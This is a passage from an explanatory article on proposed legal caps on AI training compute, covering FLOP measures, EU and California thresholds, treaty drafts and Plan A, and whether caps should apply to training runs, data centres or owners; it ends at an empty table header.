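# Caps on the computing power and training scale of any one company or country in AI governance proposals

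## What does it mean to cap an AI developer's computing power?

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much computing power, or "compute", someone may use to train or run AI systems. The limit can apply to one training run, to a data centre, or to all the computing power a company or country holds. Since 2023, treaty drafts, advocacy plans, export rules and bills have put forward limits of all these kinds, and most remain proposals.

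### What developers do with compute

Today's AI models are very large collections of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. To train a language model, a program has it predict the next word in a piece of text, then adjusts the parameters to make its predictions slightly better. The program repeats this over trillions of words. Post-training is further training after this main run. In one common form, the model attempts a task, the result is scored, and the training program uses the score to adjust the parameters again. Inference means running the trained model to produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answer or a step in an AI agent's work.

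Developers also run many experiments that never become products. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and training. In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So a rule that counted only the final training of released models would probably miss most of OpenAI's computing.

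### FLOP, FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. These totals are usually written as powers of ten, so 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), a New York Times article reprinted in the Italian magazine Internazionale, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-1 took about 1.8 × 10^19 operations in 2018 and GPT-4 about 2.1 × 10^25 in 2023.

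The total computation needed to train a model depends mainly on the model's size and the amount of training data. A standard rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and then by six. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion word fragments would therefore need about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast hardware can work. FLOP/s is to FLOP as a car's speed is to the distance it travels. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so 10,000 of them can perform about 10^19. In practice, chips run below peak speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40 percent of its peak speed, the cluster would complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in about a month and a 10^26 FLOP run in between nine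 and ten months. A cap on speed therefore limits the size of a training run only if the run's duration is also capped.

Companies own many kinds of chip, and H100-equivalents measure a mixed stock by the number of H100s that would match its performance. For each type of chip, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides the chip's peak speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

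Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers. The H100's 10^15 FLOP/s applies to 16-bit numbers, and with 8-bit numbers the same chip does about twice as many operations per second. A legal cap in FLOP/s that did not specify the precision would therefore be ambiguous by a factor of two. Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits where it can. Peak speed is also only a proxy for useful work because, as Epoch AI notes, a chip's real value depends on the task.

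### Why regulators look to compute

The fullest statement of the case comes from Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Building AI takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy and share at almost no cost, and that makes them hard to control. Compute needs physical machines. Regulators can detect those machines, count them and withhold them, and a small number of firms dominate the steps in making them. (Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the sole maker of the most advanced lithography machines that TSMC needs.)

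Two years later, detection still looks feasible for the biggest sites. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in one place and a lot of electricity. Even without legal powers, Epoch AI tracks large data centres using satellite images and building permits.

A company that knows its own chips can add up its computing power, but an outsider has to infer it. Sastry and colleagues describe compute as easy to measure, report and verify, yet Epoch AI's estimate of the compute that Google DeepMind used at the end of 2025 ranges from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A regulator who can demand records would not face that problem, but a foreign government without inspection rights would.

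The record is weakest on withholding compute. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents there through 2025, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Even with this serious leak, the controls left China with far less compute than an open market would probably have supplied, so calling compute "excludable" seems right as a matter of degree.

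Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms and chips make a given capability cheaper to reach over time, that some narrow models could be dangerous despite needing little compute, and that control over compute could itself concentrate power. They list physically enforced compute caps among many possible tools, and say they disagree among themselves about which tools would be desirable.

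### Hard caps and reporting thresholds

A hard cap is a legal ban on an activity above a set amount of compute. Above a reporting threshold, the activity stays legal but duties such as disclosure or testing apply. The two are easy to confuse because both are written simply as a number of FLOP. The best-known numbers in force are reporting thresholds.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes under Article 51 that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This places the model in the class of models with systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A provider may argue that its model does not belong in the class despite exceeding the threshold, and the Commission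 may amend the threshold. The Commission can also press a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, but exceeding the threshold is not sufficient grounds for doing so.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other post-training. Developers must publish a transparency report when they release a frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

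Neither law limits the size of the model a company may train. A developer planning a run of 10^28 FLOP would have to do more paperwork and testing, but could then go ahead. Under a hard cap of 10^26 FLOP, the same developer would have to shrink the run by a factor of 100 or abandon it. Licensing falls between these two approaches, because a developer may exceed the threshold only with an authority's permission. How restrictive it is depends on how often the authority grants that permission.

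### How much compute there is now

AI companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the figures here are outside estimates. The largest in Epoch AI's published key findings is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Bhatia estimates nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives 1.3 × 10^27 for a model that is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this figure is speculative and deserves less weight. About 10^27 FLOP is a reasonable working figure for the largest runs in late 2026, which is 100 times the European threshold and ten times the Californian one.

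Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. GPT-6 Astra came about a year after Grok 4 and used about twice as much training compute, which falls short of that pace. The public evidence does not show whether growth in single runs has slowed or outsiders have been unable to estimate the size of the largest runs.

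Data centres are easier to see. According to Epoch AI, the size of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Meta's Prometheus site was the largest in May 2026, with about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), would reach 1.1 million in July. By November Epoch AI was describing Colossus 2 as the world's largest. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and runs at 40 percent of it, a site of the projected size would pass California's threshold within three days and could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about two weeks.

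For the compute that each leading developer uses, whether it owns the chips or rents them, Epoch AI gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
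| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the world total at around 20 million in May 2026, so even allowing for some growth in the intervening months, the five developers were using well under half of it. OpenAI's compute grew about seventeenfold in two years, and Josh You writes that the top developers may take a much larger share of the world's supply within a few years.

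A ranking by ownership looks different, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google held the most because of the chips it designs for itself.

The gap between countries is wider still. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. If 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents were a third of China's stock, China had about 2 million at the end of 2025, not much more than OpenAI alone was using. All these figures will date quickly because the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months.

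### What a cap has to settle

The first of three questions in the debate over these proposals is what to count. A cap could apply to the total computing power used to train one model (such as Grok 4), the hardware at one site (such as Colossus 2), or the chips a company rents (as OpenAI does). A limit on any one of these would not limit the other two.

The effect of a cap also depends on its level. A cap of 10^25 FLOP on training runs would have ruled out GPT-4, which was released in 2023. A cap of 10^28 FLOP would have ruled out no known training run so far, but if the computing power used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, they would reach that cap in about a year and a half.

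The last question is whom the cap is meant to protect. Some proposals are meant to protect everyone from an AI system that its makers cannot control, so the absolute amount of compute matters, whoever owns it. Others are meant to protect citizens, competitors or other countries from a single actor that grows too powerful, so what matters is how much compute one actor has compared with the rest. A cap that serves one aim may not serve the other. A company with half the world's chips could keep each training run below a limit of 10^26 FLOP, while a start-up that rented a large cluster for a few weeks could exceed it with its first model.

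## What have treaty drafts and advocacy plans proposed since 2023?

Since 2023, private campaigners and researchers have written at least ten proposals to cap the compute used for advanced AI, or to halt its development under certain conditions. No state has signed any of them, and none has legal force.

The same few people wrote several of these texts. Tolga Bilge drafted a treaty in 2023 and co-wrote the plan *A Narrow Path* in 2024 with Andrea Miotti. Miotti had co-written another treaty draft in 2023. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who called for a ceiling on computing power early in 2023, co-founded the institute whose staff published a detailed agreement in 2025. If two drafts use the same number, that may only be because their authors know each other's work.

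### Ceilings proposed in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. A week later, Yudkowsky replied in TIME magazine that the letter asked for too little. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs, cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, and lower the cap over the years as training methods improved. Governments and militaries would get no exemption. States would track every AI chip sold and be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. Yudkowsky gave no figure for the cap. Governments did not act on the article, but later drafts kept the falling cap and applied it to militaries too.

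Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, another open letter called for an international AI safety treaty. Its signatories, including the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, wanted worldwide limits on the compute used to train any one model, a procedure for lowering those limits, a joint safety laboratory and a commission to monitor compliance. The letter didn't specify the limits, but Bilge, who was behind it, proposed some in a separate draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), the draft would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP and let nobody exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher limit is just above the estimate of GPT-4's training compute, and the limit for ordinary companies is about 1/200 of that estimate.

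Miotti, then at the London AI company Conjecture, wrote a fuller text with Akash Wasil. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require each state to prohibit civilian and military AI systems above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP. Anyone developing or using a system at or above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP would have to show that they follow safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. States would also ban human-level AI, regardless of how much compute it required.

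The prohibition covers deployment, possession and use as well as development. Read literally, it would have required states to shut down GPT-4, which was trained with about 20 times the permitted compute and was already widely used. Later drafts mostly avoid this by banning only new training.

Enforcement is the least detailed part of Miotti's text. States would police their own territory, report where their large concentrations of hardware are, and refer suspected violations to the United Nations Security Council. They would then negotiate "in good faith" to create an international agency. Until that agency existed, a yearly conference in Geneva would review the thresholds. The definition of a FLOP as a 32-bit operation is also a problem, because developers now do most training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and could argue that hardly any of a run's operations count. In the forum post announcing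 the draft, also titled *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the co-author invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail, and another group did so two years later.

### Higher limits, and limits with conditions

*A Narrow Path* (2024), written by Miotti, Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport for the campaign group ControlAI, proposed preventing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every intellectual task) for 20 years. Its ban starts at a much higher level of compute than those proposed in 2023. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements, lists two strict limits for this one: 10^27 FLOP for a training run and 10^19 FLOP/s for hardware, about the speed of 10,000 H100s. Developers would need a licence starting at 10^25 FLOP or 10^17 FLOP/s. They would need another licence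 before modifying a model to make it more capable, regardless of the compute involved. An authority would approve large runs in advance, cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities, and inspectors would visit sites.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed similar limits in the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Koopmanschap and Barten list bans above 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s, with licensing from 10^25 FLOP and 10^18 FLOP/s. Aguirre's speed limit would apply to AI systems in operation, so it would restrict how a company runs a model as well as how it trains one. In his example of "gate closure", the United States first tells companies to stop any larger runs. The United States, China and other chip-making countries eventually reach an agreement, which an international agency enforces.

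Aguirre also specified which computation counts towards a model's total more fully than most authors did. The Keep the Future Human *Appendixes* start from a single output of a model and trace back the digital computations that could have changed it. By that test, the compute an older model uses to write training data for a newer one should count towards the newer one's total, so a developer could not lower the reported total by moving part of the work into an earlier step.

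The conditional AI safety treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed, also in 2025, would require audits above a compute threshold rather than cap compute. AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and revise it. Developers could legally cross it, but auditors would then examine the model during development, along with the developer's security and management. Development would stop only if the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, whether from loss of human control, some other malfunction or malicious use. The treaty would ideally cover private and public developers, both civilian and military. It would need the participation of the United States and China to work, and each state would have to enforce the pauses itself. An international laboratory would get no exemption.

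The proposal is ambiguous about whether inconclusive tests would trigger a pause. It asks that the institutes "be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which would put the burden of proof on the developer. But it also ties the pause to a determination that the model does pose such a risk, which would put the burden on the institutes. Scholefield and colleagues report that Britain's institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe, so almost any frontier model might have to stop under the first reading. Under the second, a dangerous model could go ahead because nobody had proved the danger.

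*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" and deals mostly with the mechanisms for a pause. Most of its authors are independent researchers, and one is from the campaign group PauseAI. They describe chips that count their own operations and stop at a limit, and licences that expire after a chip has performed an allotted number of FLOP. They also consider restricting how many chips can communicate at high speed. They concede that a developer might evade a per-chip limit by splitting one large run into many small ones, and that better methods for training across distant sites weaken the networking restriction. A multilateral body would set the rules, while national agencies would license chips, seize illicit ones and fine violators.

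The compute threshold at which the button would be pressed is less clear. Koopmanschap and Barten record a strict limit of 10^25 FLOP for this proposal. But the proposal's own paper mentions 10^25 only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, where crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny". Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the group may well have intended the strict limit. Still, the wording supports a weaker reading, and it would be a mistake to count this as a firm proposal for a ban at 10^25.

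Al Ramiah and colleagues also want production quotas for high-performance AI chips, which governments would divide among manufacturers much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled substances. Export agencies could cap the number of chips any one buyer can purchase. This cap would limit a company's total holdings, at least for chips that cross a border, but Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest no numbers.

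### Two detailed drafts from late 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book's website carries *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and any post-training run above 10^23. All further training of a model that predates the treaty counts as post-training, so the lower limit would apply to every model now in use. Companies could keep running those models but could improve them only a little.

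Under the draft, a state would have to report any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP before it begins and hand over the training code. A new International Superintelligence Agency could refuse, monitor or pause the run. If the agency did not respond within 30 days, the run could go ahead unless the agency extended the deadline. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission. The draft avoids the problem in Miotti's definition by counting either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total number of operations in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher.

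The limit on training runs depends on a much tighter rule for hardware. States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into sites that the agency monitors. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. An owner who followed the rule could therefore carry out a run in the reporting range undetected, but could hardly reach the banned scale. Someone might secretly link many such clusters to do so, so the draft would also require the agency to track new chips from the factory onwards.

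A council of 15 states would oversee the agency, made up of the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. A two-thirds vote could permit larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. If sanctions and other pressure failed, states could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against any violator, even a country that had never joined the treaty. Yudkowsky had called for airstrikes in 2023. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms, since a limit on compute would not stop smaller runs from becoming more capable.

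*If Anyone Builds It* states that its authors are not policymakers, that its numbers are best guesses, and that governments would probably spread the provisions over several treaties.

In November, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a version with more attention to politics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ban above 10^24 FLOP, the monitored range from 10^22 FLOP and the limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It replaces the council of 15 with one that starts with only the United States and China. Scher and colleagues assume very little trust between the two, so each would also gather its own intelligence to check on the other. Other states would join over time, drawn by security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, or pushed by sanctions.

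The ban would make it illegal to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B again, though neither was the largest model of its day. Scher and colleagues put their training compute at about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. They accepted that the agreement would give up useful capabilities, end the United States' lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They believed that it would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states implemented it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it and that the political will did not exist. A year later, no such agreement exists, and the largest training runs have grown.

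### The levels side by side

The figures below for *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and the post-training limit for MIRI's agreement, come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Bilge's figures come from the review by Scholefield and colleagues.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Oversight from | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge's treaty draft (2023) | 10^23 FLOP outside a joint laboratory; 2.5 × 10^25 for all | – | – |
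| Miotti and Wasil (2023) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | States report large concentrations |
| *A Narrow Path* (2024) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s; licence from 10^17 |
| *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s; licence from 10^18 |
| Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | No fixed level; pause if risk is unacceptable | Safety institutes decide | Suppliers and cloud companies report |
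| Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) | 10^25 FLOP, on the stricter reading | 10^25 FLOP, on the weaker reading | Chip quotas, without figures |
| If Anyone Builds It (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |

The thresholds for banning training runs differ by a factor of 10,000 if Bilge's limit for companies is included. The largest runs of late 2026 use roughly 10^27 FLOP, so a ban above 10^24 would shrink them a thousandfold, while a ban above 10^27 would stop them from growing. When ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, 10^27 FLOP was nearly 50 times the estimate for GPT-4's training, but developers have since reached it.

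Nearly all of these limits apply to a single run, system or cluster, and they are the same for every company and country, except for Bilge's joint laboratory. This makes the rule simple to state and avoids negotiation over shares, but it doesn't cap anyone's total compute. At 40 percent of peak speed, the chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could complete a run of just under 10^24 FLOP about every 24 minutes. Under either of the late-2025 drafts, the authorities could refuse permission for any of those runs, and the research restrictions would forbid many of them, but neither draft sets a numerical limit on the compute OpenAI could hold or use in a year.

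Limits on chip supply come closer to a cap on total compute. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and find production caps in only two, the Pause Button and MIRI's agreement. A production cap would limit the world's compute, but one company could still buy most of it. Only the buyer ceilings in the Pause Button paper would directly prevent that.

### Plan A's national quotas and Plan S

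*AI 2040: Plan A*, the most recent of the major plans, gives countries their own computing totals. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether but can delay it until the world is ready. The plan is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In its announcement, the group calls this a recommendation, not a prediction.

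*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a scenario in which the United States and China, and by extension everyone else, agree to pause research on AI capabilities. Each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure. New training runs then stop worldwide, while inspectors verify that the chips are only doing inference. Training resumes after long negotiations, and an international consortium steers it.

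*Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which countries agree to quotas as the economy expands. Their total production of compute and robots can grow by at most a factor of four a year. By 2032 the United States has a ceiling of 5 billion H100-equivalents and 80 million robots. Companies want more of both, so permits become scarce, and those for robots cost around $200,000 each.

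Plan A's quotas are hard national caps, but very high ones. The American ceiling for 2032 is about 250 times all the AI compute in the world in May 2026. The fourfold growth limit would not bind at today's pace either, since new capacity per quarter has been doubling every nine months, or about 2.5-fold a year. The quotas are meant for a future in which AI and robots build more AI and robots, and growth would otherwise exceed fourfold.

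The reviewer expects the quotas to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because there is no obvious formula for them. The reviewer writes that limits proportional to population would reduce China's lead over the United States, and that the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. A uniform limit on training runs avoids this argument, which may be one reason so many other drafts chose it.

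Plan A also tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, partly by making companies publish their research so that they gain less from doing it. Several commenters on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement doubted that this part would work. One imagined a safety institute with 200 staff trying to judge subtle advances in foreign models while handling unrelated complaints, and guessed that such rules could slow progress by a factor of two at most. This commenter argued that governments would be better at controlling chips and factories, which are physical objects. Another commenter, who had worked on the project, preferred a variant that heavily restricts the supply of compute, and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases even if algorithms kept improving.

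The scenario also contains an alternative called Plan S, a complete and lasting pause. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for preferring Plan A: a total pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, perhaps in worse political circumstances than today's, and the longer it lasted, the greater the chance that someone would build superintelligence in secret. However, one author wrote in the LessWrong discussion that Plan S is a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

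The commenter who distrusted the regulators suggested making such a pause harder to reverse. Governments would destroy many of the existing chips, along with the chip factories and their machines, so that a new race could start only after 10 to 20 years of rebuilding. The plan's side replied that this might be as good as Plan A, except that a secret project with 100,000 chips, which would gain little advantage in a world full of data centres, could be decisive in a world that had dismantled them. The commenter answered that spies would probably find such a project, and that governments willing to destroy their own chip factories would not hesitate to bomb it.

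## Should a cap apply to a training run, a data centre or an owner?

Most of the drafts limit a single training run. A law could instead limit the hardware at one site, or all the hardware that one company or country holds. The choice affects who has to report, what a regulator can check and how a developer could get round the rule.

| Cap on | What the regulator measures | Who reports | What the cap mainly limits |
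|---|---|---|---|
| A training run | Total FLOP used to train one model | The developer, before the run starts | How capable any one model becomes |
| A data centre or linked cluster | Number of chips, or FLOP/s | The site's operator | How fast anyone could train a large model or run many copies of it |
| A company or country | Chips or FLOP, added up over all sites and runs | Chip sellers, cloud companies and the holder | How much AI work one actor can do in total |

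A government can collect reports at several of these points. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a requirement for American companies to report large data centres, frontier training runs and large foreign jobs on their cloud services to the government. The aim was to prevent undetected frontier runs. President Trump revoked the executive order behind this requirement in January 2025.

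### Limits on a training run

A per-run cap addresses the fear that one model will become too capable to control, and a developer can estimate the size of a run in advance. Belfield expected regulators to have few runs to watch, because only a handful of companies could train frontier models, and only once or twice a year. The number of runs depends heavily on the threshold, though. Epoch AI estimates that the first notable model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

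Someone also has to check the developer's figure. For any run above 10^22 FLOP, Scher and colleagues would require the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Chips might eventually help with this checking. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes hardware that could produce verifiable reports of how much compute a job used while protecting the developer's secrets.

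A cap on individual training runs would still leave out most of a developer's research computing, because each experiment can stay below the limit. This is not unique to OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, which draws on evidence that emerged when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public.

A developer could also train a model up to the limit and then improve it through a series of legal post-training runs. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, but its article on training has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. Inspectors could refuse a run above 10^22 FLOP, but a hundred runs just below that level would total nearly 10^24 FLOP without anyone's approval, unless the draft's separate research restrictions applied to them.

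The obvious remedy is to count a model's whole history, including all post-training and the compute that older models used to write its training data. California's law already counts later fine-tuning, and Aguirre's tracing rule goes further. But if a company trains its next model on conversations with its current chatbot, a strict tracing rule would count the inference that produced those conversations, so the company would have to log a large part of its ordinary business.

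Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are an even harder case. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the weights of many are public. If the limit counted all past training, these models would exceed it from the start, and even the smallest modification would be forbidden. A separate allowance for post-training avoids that, but it also has to be cumulative, and nobody has a complete record of how thousands of users have modified a public model.

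### How a speed limit becomes a size limit

The size of a training run is the hardware's speed multiplied by how long the run lasts. Hardware that performs 10^20 FLOP/s reaches 10^27 FLOP in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. At 10^19 FLOP/s, the same run takes 10^8 seconds, or about 3.2 years. The table gives the times for clusters of several sizes at full use, counting an H100 as 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Hardware | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
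|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
| 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 116 days | 3.2 years | 317 years |
| 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 2.8 hours | 28 hours | 116 days |
| 10^21 FLOP/s (1 million H100s) | 17 minutes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |

At a more realistic 40 percent of peak speed, every time in the table is two and a half times as long. The 116 days become more than nine months, and the 3.2 years become nearly eight years.

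*A Narrow Path* would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and hardware above 10^19 FLOP/s, but the hardware limit is much stricter. Frontier runs take months, and in 100 days a site at the hardware limit could complete at most 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a tenth of the limit on runs. At 40 percent of peak speed, it would complete 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, less than twice the estimate for GPT-4. The limit on runs would therefore matter only if several sites trained one model together or a run lasted for years. Aguirre's limits are more closely matched, because hardware at the 10^20 FLOP/s limit could reach the 10^27 FLOP limit on runs in about four months at full speed.

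MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites makes a banned training run of 10^24 FLOP impractical, but it does much less to prevent post-training runs above the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP. If the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half of peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume, a cluster of 16 would pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks. Lowering the cluster limit to 8 H100-equivalents, which they mention as a possible revision, would only extend this to about five months.

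### Limits on a data centre

Regulators can find a large site even if its owner reports nothing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. A satellite-image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. At a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and a cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

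The ban in *A Narrow Path* starts at roughly 10,000 H100s, close to the smallest site that a foreign government could reliably spot from orbit. Its licensing threshold for hardware, about 100 H100s, is far below that. The detection estimate is itself uncertain, because it rests on one analysis of public data and assumes that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, though intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than outside researchers can.

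Auditors could check whether chips at a known site are busy without learning what the chips are computing. Belfield describes a proposal to do this by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an unreported training run.

The main way round a facility cap is to link several sites that each comply with it. Large developers may spread a training run over several sites anyway, because it may need more power than one site can get. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if past trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, which is the output of about nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial site uses. An older forecast, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimates that a network of American data centres could support runs of between 2 × 10^28 and 2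 × 10^30 FLOP if the links between them were fast enough.

The largest successful decentralised training run so far has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a blog essay defending Plan A. This is weak evidence that a facility cap would hold against the biggest developers, because a company that can lay dedicated fibre between its own campuses should find this easier than a loose group of participants would.

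To close the gap, a law would have to treat linked sites as one. Scher and colleagues count chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their host machines total more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work together. Owners could not split a cluster or rotate chips among sites to escape the rule. States would keep a register of clusters, including serial numbers and connections, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* discusses hardware-based ways to verify how a cluster is connected and to limit the number of chips in it.

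This broad definition is workable in MIRI's agreement because a large cluster stays legal once inspectors can monitor it. Under a hard cap on size, the same definition would turn chips serving thousands of unrelated customers into one illegal cluster, because cloud companies connect their data centres by links much faster than 25 gigabits per second. The law could count only chips that work on the same job. But then the regulator would need to know what every chip is doing, whereas a facility cap was attractive because counting hardware might be enough.

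### Limits on an owner

A per-entity cap covers the experiments, parallel training runs and inference that the other caps leave out. It would also limit how many AI agents a company could run at once. In theory, it is the easiest cap to avoid, because a company could place chips in subsidiaries, rent capacity or have a partner run its models. The law would therefore have to add together the computing power of all companies under common control, including rented chips, and the regulator would have to read contracts and shareholder registers as well as count hardware.

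Suppose a law limits each entity to 2 million H100-equivalents. A cloud company owns 3 million. It uses 1 million for its own work, rents 1.5 million to an AI developer under a long exclusive contract, and rents 500,000 by the hour to small customers. The developer owns another 100,000. An investor holds 30 percent of each company. A control rule counts chips towards whoever can direct their use, through a contract or a large enough shareholding.

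| Attribution rule | Cloud company | Developer | Investor | Who exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
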